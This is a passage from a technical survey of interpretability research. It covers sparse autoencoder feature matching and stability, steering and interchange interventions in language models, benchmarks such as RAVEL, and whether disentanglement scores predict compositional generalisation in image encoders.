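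The baseline also depends on how strict the matching is. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (Jedryszek and Crook, 2026) matches features twice, once by the directions that detect them (the encoder) and once by the directions that rebuild the activations (the decoder). It counts a feature as shared only if the two matchings agree and both similarities exceed 0.7. Across three seeds, less than 2% of active features in ordinary TopK autoencoders met this standard. A penalty on large weights raised the share to about 35%, but at k = 40 it left only 1,699 of 16,384 features active. The number of shared features therefore grew much less than the percentage, from at most about 330 to roughly 600. The similarity threshold is needed because the two matchings can agree even when the matched directions are not very similar, as *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse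 Autoencoders* (2026) shows.

### The same concept in images and text

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, made this kind of comparison with vision-language models, which place images and captions in a common space. They trained separate autoencoders on the images and the captions, then paired features whose activations on matching images and captions had a correlation of at least 0.6. They computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine similarity) for each pair.

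The mean distance between image and text features was 0.560. For autoencoders trained on the same kind of data with different seeds, it was 0.168 for images and 0.170 for text. Switching from images to text therefore changed the directions much more than switching seeds did. When Lee and colleagues chose image and text features separately for each of 65 human-labelled object categories, the mean distance was 0.511.

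Some of the gap may come from unstable features. For pairs where both features ranked in the top 5% for stability, the image-text distance was only 0.27. That figure isn't directly comparable with the baseline of 0.17, which includes less stable features.

Lee and colleagues matched features by when they fired, so they could measure differences in direction fairly. Matching by direction would have favoured pairs that already pointed the same way. To compare features across two domains of text, a researcher can run both autoencoders on the same documents and match features by their activations.

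The two kinds of similarity can disagree completely. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, prove that two features can have the same direction and never fire together, or always fire together in fixed proportion and have perpendicular directions. They measure how much features fire together as

E[hⱼhₖ] / √(E[hⱼ²] · E[hₖ²])

where hⱼ and hₖ are the activations of the two features.

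One autoencoder may also split a feature that another keeps whole. Suppose one dictionary has a single feature for legal language, and another has four features with the same direction, each active on a different quarter of the cases where the single feature is active. All four have a direction similarity of 1 with the broad feature, but the formula gives each of them 0.5 if activations are equally strong in every quarter. One-to-one matching would pair the broad feature with one of the four and leave the other three unmatched. Suvorikova and colleagues therefore use optimal transport, which can divide one feature's weight among several partners.

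Similar directions and activations don't guarantee that two features affect the model's output in the same way. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) recommends testing this separately and reporting how many matched pairs pass.

### Unstable features in a stable subspace

Features that fail to match can still contain the same information. Suppose one autoencoder uses four perpendicular directions, and another uses

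½(1, 1, 1, 1), ½(1, 1, −1, −1), ½(1, −1, 1, −1), ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

with each direction written in terms of the first four. Every similarity between the two sets is 0.5 or −0.5, so no pair reaches 0.7. But each direction in one set is an exact combination of those in the other, so the two sets span the same four-dimensional subspace.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 that differed only in random seed, each with 16,384 features and k = 64. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other autoencoders, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. More training reduced this unstable share, but it levelled off at around 8%.

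The unstable features had an effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of directions uses, of about 59–65% of the space, compared with 80–81% for the stable features. Even a random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of a typical direction's squared length. There is stronger evidence that the unstable features of different autoencoders share a subspace: the main directions in one autoencoder's unstable features also accounted well for those of others, at every number of directions tested.

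Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features in 32 dimensions to see whether this instability could arise without noise. Eighty of the features pointed in general directions, and the other 20 all lay in one plane. Autoencoders recovered the first group almost perfectly from every seed. Features for the second group reappeared only about 25% of the time, because there are many ways to choose directions within a plane. The researchers don't claim that every unstable feature in a real model has this cause.

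A comparison between domains should therefore include subspaces as well as single features. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift*, measure the distance between the main subspace of a dictionary and the subspace in which the model's activations are largest in a new domain:

gap = ‖Π_new − Π_dictionary‖

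Each Π is the matrix that projects activations onto a subspace, and the double bars mean the square root of the sum of squared entries. Rotating one direction 30 degrees out of the subspace gives a gap of 0.71, and replacing it with a direction perpendicular to the subspace gives 1.41.

Lim, Kim and colleagues tested GPT-2 with prompts designed to cause false answers, using a transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that predicts the output of one part of a layer from its input. The gap was 7.63, which is what replacing about 29 directions would give. Rotating the dictionary into the new subspace closed the gap, but removing its most important features then affected the model's output less than before. Also refitting the individual directions to the new data gave better results and left a gap of 1.59. Throughout, the same features fired on the same inputs with the same strength. The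 researchers caution that this doesn't guarantee that the features kept their meanings, because the directions changed.

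## Intervening on features inside a language model

Repainting a cube changes the input, and the analyst then checks whether a feature changes. A researcher with access to a model's activations can also keep the input the same, change the feature itself and observe what happens to the output. This matters because a feature can track a property perfectly without influencing the model's output. For example, if a probe can read a city's continent from the activations, the information is present, and if changing the feature also changes the continent in the model's answer, the model uses that information.

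### Steering

Steering means adding a direction to the activations. To make a model's writing more positive, for example, a researcher can:

1. Collect prompts that bring out a positive tone and prompts that suppress it.
2. Average the activations at one layer for each group, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction v.
3. While the model writes, replace the activations h at that layer with h + αv. The number α sets the strength.
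4. Repeat with several values of α, and score each text for tone and for everything that should have stayed the same.

With a sparse autoencoder, the researcher sets one feature to a chosen value and reconstructs the activations. The reconstruction is never exact, so the researcher adds back the autoencoder's error on the original activations. Otherwise, that error would look like an effect of changing the feature.

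### Interchange

An interchange intervention copies a feature's value from the model's run on one input into its run on another. Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, give this example:

1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the activations at "Tokyo".
2. Run it on "Paris is in the continent of" and pause at the same layer, at "Paris".
3. Replace the part of the activations that belongs to the continent feature with the same part from the Tokyo run.
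4. Let the model finish. If the feature carries the continent, the answer should change from Europe to Asia.
5. Repeat with "People in Paris speak". The answer should still be French.

If the feature is a direction u of length 1, step 3 is

h_new = h_Paris + (u·h_Tokyo − u·h_Paris) u

Suppose u = (0.6, 0.8), the Paris activations are (1, 2) and the Tokyo activations are (5, 0). The feature's value is 2.2 for Paris and 3.0 for Tokyo. Replacing the Paris value with the Tokyo value changes the Paris activations to (1.48, 2.64), which have a value of 3.0 along u and the same component perpendicular to u as before.

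Steering can set a feature to any strength, whereas an interchange uses only values that the feature takes on real inputs. But an interchange needs a second input and an expected answer for each pair of inputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of interchanges that produce the expected answer.

### An effect matrix

Both procedures should yield two results: the effect on the intended concept and the effect on all the others. Suppose a researcher steers three features and measures how much each one changes the log-odds of three concepts. (Raising the log-odds by 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

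| Steered feature | Positive sentiment | Past tense | Science topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 4.0 | −1.0 | 3.0 |
| Tense | 0.5 | 6.0 | −0.5 |
| Topic | 2.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |

Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *From Isolation to Entanglement*, define two scores for such a matrix. If Sᵢⱼ is the effect of feature i on concept j, then

selectivity of feature i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σ over j ≠ i of |Sᵢⱼ|

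independence of concept i = |Sᵢᵢ| / Σ over j ≠ i of |Sⱼᵢ|

The first sum runs along a row and the second down a column. The sentiment feature has a selectivity of 4/(1 + 3) = 1, so its side effects add up to as much as its intended effect. The tense feature has a selectivity of 6. The topic concept has an independence of 3/(3 + 0.5) = 0.86, which is low because the sentiment feature changes the topic as much as the topic feature does.

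The sums grow with the number of concepts, so scores from studies with different lists of concepts are not comparable. The ratios also discard the size and sign of each effect, so a feature that barely changes anything can score as highly selective. It makes sense to publish the matrix along with the scores.

### Separate features with mixed effects

Mueller and colleagues tested whether features that appear separate when measured by correlation can also be controlled separately. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences and 1,007 test sentences, and labelled each for voice, tense, sentiment and topic. They trained several kinds of sparse autoencoder on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. In some training sets, they deliberately correlated positive sentiment with the topic of science.

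The features had high DCI scores for disentanglement, informativeness and explicitness but a low score for completeness. Probes generally needed about 10 features before their performance levelled off.

They then took the feature most correlated with each concept value and set it to five times its highest activation in the training data. They measured the effects with a probe on the model's last layer. Steering raised the intended concept but also changed many others. The table shows the average scores for autoencoders trained on data where sentiment and topic had a correlation of 0.1. The third type of autoencoder learns from differences between pairs of sentences.

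| Autoencoder | Selectivity, Pythia | Selectivity, Gemma | Independence, Pythia | Independence, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.24 |
| TopK | 0.84 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.43 |
| Sparse shift | 0.29 | 0.37 | 0.42 | 0.50 |

All the average selectivities are below 1, so the side effects typically add up to more than the intended effect. But each sum covers seven to nine unintended values, out of 11 across the four concepts. With eight unintended values, a selectivity of 0.3 means that the feature changes the average unintended value 42% as much as the intended one. Some features were much more selective than average, with scores as high as 1.29. Average selectivity rose in four of six comparisons when the correlation in the training data was raised to 0.9.

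When the researchers also steered two features at once, the combined effect was almost exactly the sum of the separate effects, with an R² of at least 0.98 in every reported case. The side effects therefore don't come from features interfering with each other.

A small example shows how all these results can be true at once. Suppose features p and q are both 1 in positive sentences and 0 in others. The model's later layers raise the log-odds of positive sentiment by 2p + 2q and of a science topic by 3p − 3q. In ordinary text, p and q are always equal, so their effects on topic cancel. Both features correlate only with sentiment, and each gets a perfect disentanglement score. But steering p alone to 1 in a neutral sentence raises sentiment by 2 and science by 3. Steering both to 1 raises sentiment by 4 and leaves science unchanged, which is the sum of their separate effects. This cancellation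 requires a concept to be spread over several features, and the low completeness scores indicate that concepts are spread this way. Mueller and colleagues did not test whether the cancellation happens in these models.

Another possible explanation is that the features that detect a concept in the input differ from those that control it in the output. When the researchers instead chose features by their estimated influence on the output, the effects were larger but slightly less selective, so a poor choice of feature can't be the whole explanation. The sentences were also much simpler than ordinary text, and the researchers measured the effects with probes rather than by having readers judge the model's writing.

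### Predicting side effects

Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) measured side effects in generated text in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*. They defined 67 behaviours, such as being concise or expressing uncertainty, and found directions that reliably steered 47 to 52 of them in each of three models. For every direction, the models answered 96 prompts four times at each of five steering strengths. Another language model scored each answer for all 67 behaviours on a four-point scale.

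Between 33% and 50% of the tested pairs showed a statistically significant side effect. The median size was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 points for random directions. Scores from a second judge, from another model family, had a rank correlation of 0.93 with the first judge's scores. Some of these effects are unsurprising, since a more concise answer has less room for explanation. A single trade-off between elaborate and terse answers accounted for about 64% of the variation in the matrix.

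The cosine similarity between two behaviours' directions explained at most 19% of the variation in the side effects of steering one behaviour on the other, and the best alternative measure explained 23%. Part of the reason is that cosine similarity is symmetric, while the side effect can depend on which behaviour is steered. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough. When both effects in a pair were significant, they had opposite signs in 18–26% of cases.

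Ong and colleagues did better by estimating how a steering direction changes as it passes through later layers, then applying a probe for each behaviour. For the 10% of side effects it predicted to be largest, this method got the sign right 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. The method uses only ordinary, unsteered text.

Overlap may be a better predictor in unlearning, where researchers remove knowledge from a model. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained six language models with 254 million parameters on the same Wikipedia articles. To vary how much the models' representations of biology overlapped with those of other subjects, they let biology articles update only a small group of parameters during 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. During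 those steps, the model also had to process some of the other articles without that group.

The researchers used three distance measures, including the maximum mean discrepancy, to confirm that the activations for biology and for other subjects overlapped less. They then applied three unlearning methods to each model and compared the damage to other knowledge at the same level of forgetting. For two of the methods, the damage was about four times smaller in the most separated models than in the ordinary model. For the third, it was about 1.3 times smaller, with overlapping error bars.

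This is stronger evidence than a correlation among existing models, because the researchers changed the overlap themselves and kept the data and unlearning methods fixed. They acknowledge that the training procedure may have changed other properties too. The models fell into two clusters, at 40% or less and at 60% or more, so the experiment provides little evidence about small differences in overlap.

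### Changing one fact about a city

*RAVEL* tests whether an interchange can change one attribute of an entity and leave the rest alone. It covers cities, Nobel laureates, verbs, physical objects and occupations. For each attribute, it defines:

- Cause: the share of prompts about that attribute where the answer changes to the source's value
- Iso: the share of prompts about other attributes where the answer stays correct, averaged over those attributes
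- Disentangle: the average of Cause and Iso

Huang, Wu and colleagues compared ways of finding features in Llama2-7B. The table gives the average results, in percent, for six attributes of cities not used to train the methods.

| Method | Cause | Iso | Disentangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 |
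| Multi-task DAS | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 |

Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains a subspace so that replacing its value with the value from another prompt changes the intended answer. The multi-task version also trains on prompts whose answers should stay the same, which made its features much better isolated but less effective at changing the intended answer.

A feature with no effect would score about 49 for cities, because the model already answered 97% of these prompts correctly. The sparse autoencoder's 52.8 is therefore barely better than doing nothing. On new prompts about language, multi-task DAS had an Iso of 90.3 and a Cause of only 20.0, so it averaged 55 even though the intervention usually failed.

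Country and language were hard to separate with all five methods that used labels, as were latitude and longitude, but language and continent could be separated. An imperfect score doesn't always mean a method has failed, since the model may not store the two attributes separately. The benchmark also counts some sensible changes as errors. If an intervention moves Paris to Japan, Iso still requires the model to place it in Europe. This is a fair way to test whether two features are separable, but it doesn't work well for testing whether the model reasons consistently about the new fact.

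Later benchmarks kept the basic design. *MIB* (2025) uses the country, continent and language of cities. Half its prompts are about the attribute that the intervention should change and half are about attributes that should stay the same, so copying all the activations from one city to another fails. *SAEBench* (2025) adapts the test to sparse autoencoders by learning which features to copy. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) trains a language feature with five examples where the answer should change for every one where it should not. *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?* (2026) applies the same three scores to tasks about formal systems of classes, and averages within groups of prompts first so that large groups don't dominate the scores.

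These tests usually require a labelled answer for every pair of prompts. In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) replace those labels with a list of possible answers, a rule for how an interchange should change the answer, and the model's own probabilities. On *MIB*, their method did about as well as one trained on labelled pairs. A version trained to work with or without a source prompt produced the requested answer in 94.8% of new cases without one.

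### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can produce activations that never occur on real inputs, and the model's response to them may be weak evidence of how it normally works. Setting a feature to five times its maximum, as Mueller and colleagues did, carries this risk. Interchanges can also produce such activations, even though each copied value comes from a real input. For example, if natural activations fill a circle of radius 1, combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the circle, 1.41 from its centre.

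*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) found that interventions using steering directions, sparse autoencoders and distributed alignment search (DAS) can shift a model's internal representations away from those it normally produces. These shifts are harmless for many purposes if they don't affect later layers, but can be misleading if they activate a part of the network that is normally inactive.

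In one example, the network chooses class A if any of three hidden units is active. One of these units is active only when h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄ is positive. The natural values of (h₁, h₂, h₃, h₄) are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B, so this unit is never active naturally. The class A average minus the class B average is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this difference to the first class B example gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises the unit's value to 0.5 and activates it. The network now chooses class A, as the researcher intended, but only because of a unit that plays no part in its normal choices.

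The damage can also stay hidden until the context changes. In an extended version of the example, a context signal of 0.9 normally has no effect, but after the intervention it makes the network predict a third class.

Several controls help:

- **Limit the strength.** Ong and colleagues first found the range in which each direction could be steered without degrading the text. They also repeated the measurements with random directions.
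- **Report the shift.** Measure how far the changed activations are from natural ones, and compare this with the distance between two natural samples.
- **Test other contexts.** An intervention that looks harmless with one kind of prompt may have effects with another.
- **Move the activations back.** If the effect disappears when the researcher replaces the changed activations with the nearest mixture of natural ones, the shift may have caused it. A mixture isn't always natural either. In the example above, halfway between the two class A examples, the network no longer chooses class A.
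- **Follow the natural path.** If activations for the months lie on a circle, a straight line from January to July leaves the circle and crosses its centre. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) steers along the curve instead.

Grant and colleagues also trained interventions to stay close to natural activations that have the intended values. In a simulation, this reduced a measure of the shift away from natural activations from 0.032 to 0.007, with interchange accuracy above 99% in both cases. Smaller shifts also went with better accuracy on a new set of classes, and the size of the shift explained 73% of the variance in that accuracy. But even a small shift can activate a hidden unit, so none of these controls is guaranteed to work.

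### Predicting mistakes on unfamiliar inputs

If a model answers correctly because it computes a certain intermediate value, a failure to compute that value should predict a mistake. *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2025) tested this idea on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with five tasks. One task was to determine whether an item's price lies between two amounts.

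Their main method, counterfactual simulation, starts with a feature that earlier interchanges have linked to the intermediate value. The researcher copies the feature's value from a new input into runs on inputs that the model answers correctly. If those runs usually give the answer that the copied value should produce, the method predicts that the model's answer to the new input is correct. The method doesn't need examples of wrong answers.

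The researchers then changed the inputs in ten ways that should not have affected the correct answers but made the model less accurate. For five of these tests, the table shows the AUROC of two methods for telling correct answers from wrong ones. The first method uses the probability the model gave its answer, calculated in whichever of four ways worked best. The second is a probe trained on the activations at the last token of the prompt.

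| Task and change | Model's confidence | Probe | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price ranges, new currency format | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.86 |
| Completing a sentence with a name, new language | 0.77 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Facts about entities, new examples in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice questions, distracting text | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Following instructions, longer prompts | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.86 |

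Counterfactual simulation was best in eight of the ten tests and raised the average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. On familiar inputs, the probe for price ranges had scored 0.96 and counterfactual simulation 0.91, so choosing between them by those scores would have meant choosing the wrong method.

Using a causal feature explains only part of the gain. An ordinary probe trained on the causal features for price ranges scored 0.69 with the new currency format, only slightly better than the probe on the last token. In that test, how the researchers used the feature mattered more than whether it was causal.

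The approach also depends on knowing how the model solves the task. On familiar multiple-choice questions, it did slightly worse than using the model's confidence (0.79 against 0.81). Those questions cover many subjects and share little except their format, so the researchers could only partly explain how the model answers them.

Features with higher interchange accuracy generally predicted mistakes better, but not when that accuracy was close to 1. Some features in early layers had strong causal effects and still predicted mistakes poorly. The researchers suggest that the model computes these features easily whether or not it answers correctly.

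## Whether the scores predict generalisation in controlled image experiments

In datasets of simple images, researchers know every factor behind every image, so they can test directly whether encoders with better scores do better in new conditions. The usual experiment is:

1. Train many encoders with different methods, settings and random seeds.
2. Compute one or more scores for each encoder.
3. Freeze the encoders, and train a predictor on each one's features using only some factor values, such as red objects.
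4. Measure the predictor's error on the values or combinations left out, such as blue objects.
5. Compute the correlation between score and error across the encoders.

The encoder's own training images matter a lot. If the encoder trained on both red and blue objects, a blue object is new only to the predictor. If it trained only on red ones, its features for a blue object may be wrong before the predictor uses them.

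There are also three ways to hold out images. Suppose the robot's objects come in sizes from 1 to 10. An interpolation test uses size 5 after training on sizes 4 and 6. A recombination test uses large cubes after training on small cubes and large balls. An extrapolation test uses sizes 9 and 10 after training on sizes 1 to 8.

### New colours and a real camera

Dittadi, Träuble and colleagues (2020), in *On the Transfer of Disentangled Representations in Realistic Settings*, ran this experiment with a robot finger and a cube. Seven factors vary: the angles of the finger's three joints, and the cube's colour, rotation and two coordinates. Some combinations can't occur because the finger would have to pass through the cube or the floor. The researchers rendered a million images, covering about 0.065% of the possible combinations, and took 1,809 labelled photographs of the real device.

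The experiment used 1,080 β-VAEs trained on images with eight cube colours. Half of the models trained on single images without labels, and half on pairs of images that differed in one factor. Only training on pairs, a form of weak supervision, produced encoders that fully separated the factors. Of the models trained this way, 29% had a DCI disentanglement score above 0.99.

The predictors estimated every factor except colour. This resembles the grasping robot's problem because it tests whether the position features still give the right position when the colour changes.

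| Predictor trained on | Tested on | New to the encoder? | Link between disentanglement and lower error |
|---|---|---|---|
| One colour | The other seven colours | No | Strong with trees, mild with neural networks |
| Four colours | The other four colours | No | Strong with trees, mild with neural networks |
| All eight colours | Four further colours | Yes | Weaker, but still noticeable with trees |
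| All eight colours | Real photographs | Yes | Minor at best |

The trees were gradient-boosted, which means the model combined many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of the ones before. Neural networks seemed to benefit only from very high disentanglement. Dittadi and colleagues expected such a difference because a network can unmix features more easily than trees can.

Whether features generalise can depend on the predictor trained on them. With s for shape (1 for cubes) and c for colour (1 for red) as before, let the features be z₁ = s + 0.8c and z₂ = s − 0.8c. Among blue objects, both features equal s. A tree trained on blue objects might split on z₁ at 0.5, and it would then misclassify every red ball as a cube, because a red ball has a z₁ of 0.8. A linear regression that fits the blue objects with the smallest possible weights would give each feature a weight of 0.5,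 which recovers s exactly for red objects too. A tree trained on s and c directly would also classify red objects correctly.

Adding noise to the encoders' training images made no difference when the test images were new only to the predictor, but it clearly reduced errors on new colours and on photographs. Predictors using the noise-trained encoders located the cube in photographs to within 5% of its range on average. For moving a robot from simulation to a real camera, this training choice therefore matters more than a high disentanglement score.

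### Mixed features that still generalise

Träuble, Creager and colleagues (2021), in *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data*, studied the effect of correlating two factors in the encoder's own training data. They trained 4,260 models on versions of dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D. In most versions, one pair of factors was correlated, such as an object's size and the camera's angle. They also proved that these models, which assume independent features, can match correlated data perfectly only if their features mix the factors.

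The trained models mixed the correlated factors. In Shapes3D, a measure of how hard it is to separate two factors averaged 0.38 for size and angle when their correlation was strongest, compared with 0.09 for a typical uncorrelated pair. Ordinary disentanglement scores, which are computed over all the factors at once, did not reveal this mixing. Even the model with the highest DCI score among the 180 trained on these images had two features that each mixed size and angle.

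Yet the same model generalised to combinations of size and angle that had essentially no chance of occurring in its training data. It reconstructed the images correctly and gave them sensible features. When Träuble and colleagues plotted the two mixed features, images of the same size fell along slanted lines, as did images from the same angle. The features of the unseen combinations lay where those lines extended beyond the training data.

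The evidence comes from a close look at a few models rather than a correlation across thousands, but one clear case is enough to show that generalisation does not require one feature per factor. A regular slanted grid is also easy to straighten. With 100 labelled images, a linear regression reduced the average measure of mixing from 0.38 to 0.17, though it worked less well for factors without a natural order.

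### Combinations that no model could draw

In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) tested whether models could reconstruct images with unseen combinations of factors. They trained standard VAEs, β-VAEs and FactorVAEs on dSprites and Shapes3D, and measured disentanglement with DCI.

The easiest test divided the dSprites factors into 243 combinations of ranges and left only one out of the training data: ellipses of certain sizes and rotations in one corner of the image. All the models could draw these ellipses. A harder test left out every square on the right side of the image but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. All the models failed this test, and they also failed when the training data had nothing on the right side.

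The degree of disentanglement affected the kind of mistake models made but not their success. Models with mixed features tended to draw a blob in the correct place, and models with separate features drew a familiar shape there instead of the square. The researchers also trained a decoder (the part of the model that draws the image) directly on the true factors, which are perfectly disentangled by definition, and it failed on the same combinations.

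However, a model could draw the unseen square badly even if its encoder represented it correctly, in which case a predictor might still be able to use the features. Montero, Bowers and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Lost in Latent Space*, using models whose features matched the factors almost perfectly on training images. For unseen combinations, the features shifted towards those of familiar combinations, so the encoder also contributed to the failure. Encoders trained with the true factor values as labels made the same kind of error, so the lack of labels can't be the cause.

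The same models succeeded with other combinations held out of training, including rooms with warm-coloured floors and cold-coloured walls, and cylinders against a salmon background. They failed when the missing combination paired an object's shape with that object's position or colour.

Montero and colleagues attribute this to whether the factors affect the same pixels. Floor colour and wall colour affect different parts of the image, so an encoder can learn to read each one from its own region. Shape and position together determine which pixels the object covers, so the encoder has to learn how the two combine. A disentanglement score computed on the training images can be near its maximum in both cases, so it does not predict which combinations will fail.

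Whether the scores predict generalisation in controlled image experiments is still an open question. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026), one recent attempt to answer it, describes the link between disentanglement and generalisation to new combinations as unclear, and treats interacting factors as the hard case. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) objects to tests that leave out a single corner of the space of combinations, because a test image can then have the same values as a training image for all but one of the relevant factors.

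### Predictions that drift towards the average

Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), in *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain*, compared 17 methods, including VAEs, networks trained with labels and networks pretrained on large collections of photographs. They trained more than 2,000 models, each on about 30% of a dataset's images, and used R² to measure how well each model predicted the factors in the remaining images.

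Every method had trouble with the held-out images, most of all with the photographs in MPI3D. The models partly succeeded at interpolation and recombination on Shapes3D, where the floor, walls and object are always in roughly the same places. In extrapolation tests, they mostly predicted values closer to the training average than the true values were. Models trained on small and medium objects, for example, underestimated the size of large ones.

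The errors were mostly in the factor that had changed. When only one factor was outside its training range, predictions of the others stayed nearly as accurate as usual, though they varied more between models. A robot might therefore misjudge the size of an unusually large object but still locate it.

Schott and colleagues compared DCI disentanglement with R² on the held-out images for four methods designed to separate factors. The correlation was 0.63, so the score accounted for about 40% of the variance in performance. The correlation differed between datasets and types of test. These methods also did worse overall than networks trained with labels, so choosing the best-scoring encoder among them would not have given the best predictions.

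The correlation is also partly built in, because the researchers computed DCI on the features of test images as well as training images. A high score therefore already implied that the encoder worked reasonably well on the test images. When they tried an ideal representation that separated the factors perfectly in the test images, a predictor reached an R² of at least 0.99, so the predictors weren't the bottleneck. The experiment doesn't show how to find an encoder that produces such a representation without labelled images from the new conditions.

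### Larger pretrained encoders

Most of these experiments used small encoders trained from scratch, but Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Doors of Perception*, compared five differently pretrained vision transformers with one that had no pretraining. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and let each patch draw information from the others. They trained all six models to judge whether two objects had the same shape and colour, using data in which each shape came in only two colours. A harder task was to judge whether two pairs of objects had the same relation, such as when the objects match within each pair.

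The measure of disentanglement was how well interchange interventions could replace an object's shape in the activations without changing its colour, or the reverse. Models with more successful interchanges were more accurate on familiar combinations, on new combinations of familiar shapes and colours, and on completely new shapes and colours.

The relation was positive in every setting, but with only six models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.89 to be statistically significant at the 5% level. On the harder task, the researchers left out the model without pretraining because it did no better than chance, and with five models the two rankings would have to match exactly to reach significance. They also used some images of the unseen combinations to find the shape and colour subspaces, so this measure, too, partly reflects how well the encoder already handled those combinations.

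Their other experiment is more informative because they changed the representation themselves. They trained transformers from scratch with an extra loss that encouraged the model to store shape and colour in separate parts of the activations. As an alternative, they used a loss that encouraged attention within each object in early layers and between objects in later ones. The table shows accuracy in percent.

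| Task | Extra loss | Familiar combinations | New combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare two objects | None | 76.5 | 76.0 |
| Compare two objects | Separate shape and colour | 94.6 | 86.1 |
| Compare two objects | Staged attention | 93.9 | 92.3 |
| Compare two pairs | None | 50.1 | 50.0 |
| Compare two pairs | Separate shape and colour | 54.4 | 54.1 |
| Compare two pairs | Staged attention | 50.1 | 50.1 |
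| Compare two pairs | Both | 94.1 | 77.4 |

Encouraging separation clearly improved accuracy, but more on familiar combinations than on new ones, which suggests it mainly helped the model learn the task. The separation loss also used shape and colour labels, which the ordinary training did not, so some of the gain may come from the extra information. On the easier task, staged attention was more effective for new combinations, although it did not explicitly encourage separation.

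The best recent evidence comes from Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. They tested many versions of CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, which are large image encoders pretrained on broad collections of images, and in some cases captions. They did not ask whether each factor has its own feature. They asked whether an image's features are approximately the sum of one vector for each factor value:

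features(red cube) ≈ average + u(cube) + v(red)

Each vector is the average of the features over all images with a given factor value, minus the overall average. The score is the R² of this approximation. It is computed after keeping only the directions that linear probes for the factors use and rescaling them so that a few large ones can't dominate the result.

Suppose the features are (0, 0) for a blue ball, (0, 1) for a red ball, (1, 0) for a blue cube and (1, 1) for a red cube. Every feature vector is an exact sum of a shape part and a colour part, so R² is 1. If the encoder instead gives a red cube the same features as a red ball, R² falls to 0.75, and any probe that gets red balls right will classify the red cube as a ball. Rotating the features would lower DCI disentanglement but leave R² unchanged.

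The pretrained encoders scored between 0.4 and 0.6 on three datasets, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline. Uselis and colleagues then trained linear probes on 10% of the combinations of factor values and tested them on another 10%. On all three datasets, encoders with higher scores were more accurate on the unseen combinations. This held for training shares from 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations.

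They also explain why this should happen. For factors with two values, they consider linear classifiers trained by gradient descent on different subsets of the combinations. If every such classifier gets all the combinations right and gives the same probabilities, the features must be sums of this kind, with perpendicular directions for different factors. The reverse is also true under the same conditions. Real encoders only partly meet the requirement, so the theorem describes an ideal they may approach.

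In this study the combinations were new to the probes but had not been removed from the encoders' pretraining data. The result therefore fits the first two rows of the robot-finger table, where disentanglement also helped. It is weaker evidence about images unlike anything in pretraining. The score also uses averages over all the combinations, including the held-out ones, so an analyst without images of those can't compute it in full.

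### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement arises because the experiments counted different errors. Dittadi and colleagues changed the cube's colour and measured errors only for the other factors. Montero and colleagues required the model to draw the unseen combination, and Schott and colleagues included errors for the factor that had moved outside the training range. A good disentanglement score may well mean that a position feature will still work when the colour changes, but it is no evidence that a size feature will work for sizes it was not trained on.

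DCI and the mutual information gap (MIG) distinguished good encoders from bad ones in the robot-finger images, but modularity and separated attribute predictability (SAP) did not. The β-VAE and FactorVAE scores were hard to compute because some combinations were missing. A score that requires one feature per factor would penalise the slanted grid that Träuble and colleagues found, even though the grid extended correctly to new combinations. None of the main comparisons used the interventional robustness score (IRS), so they don't show whether a worst-case measure would predict errors better.

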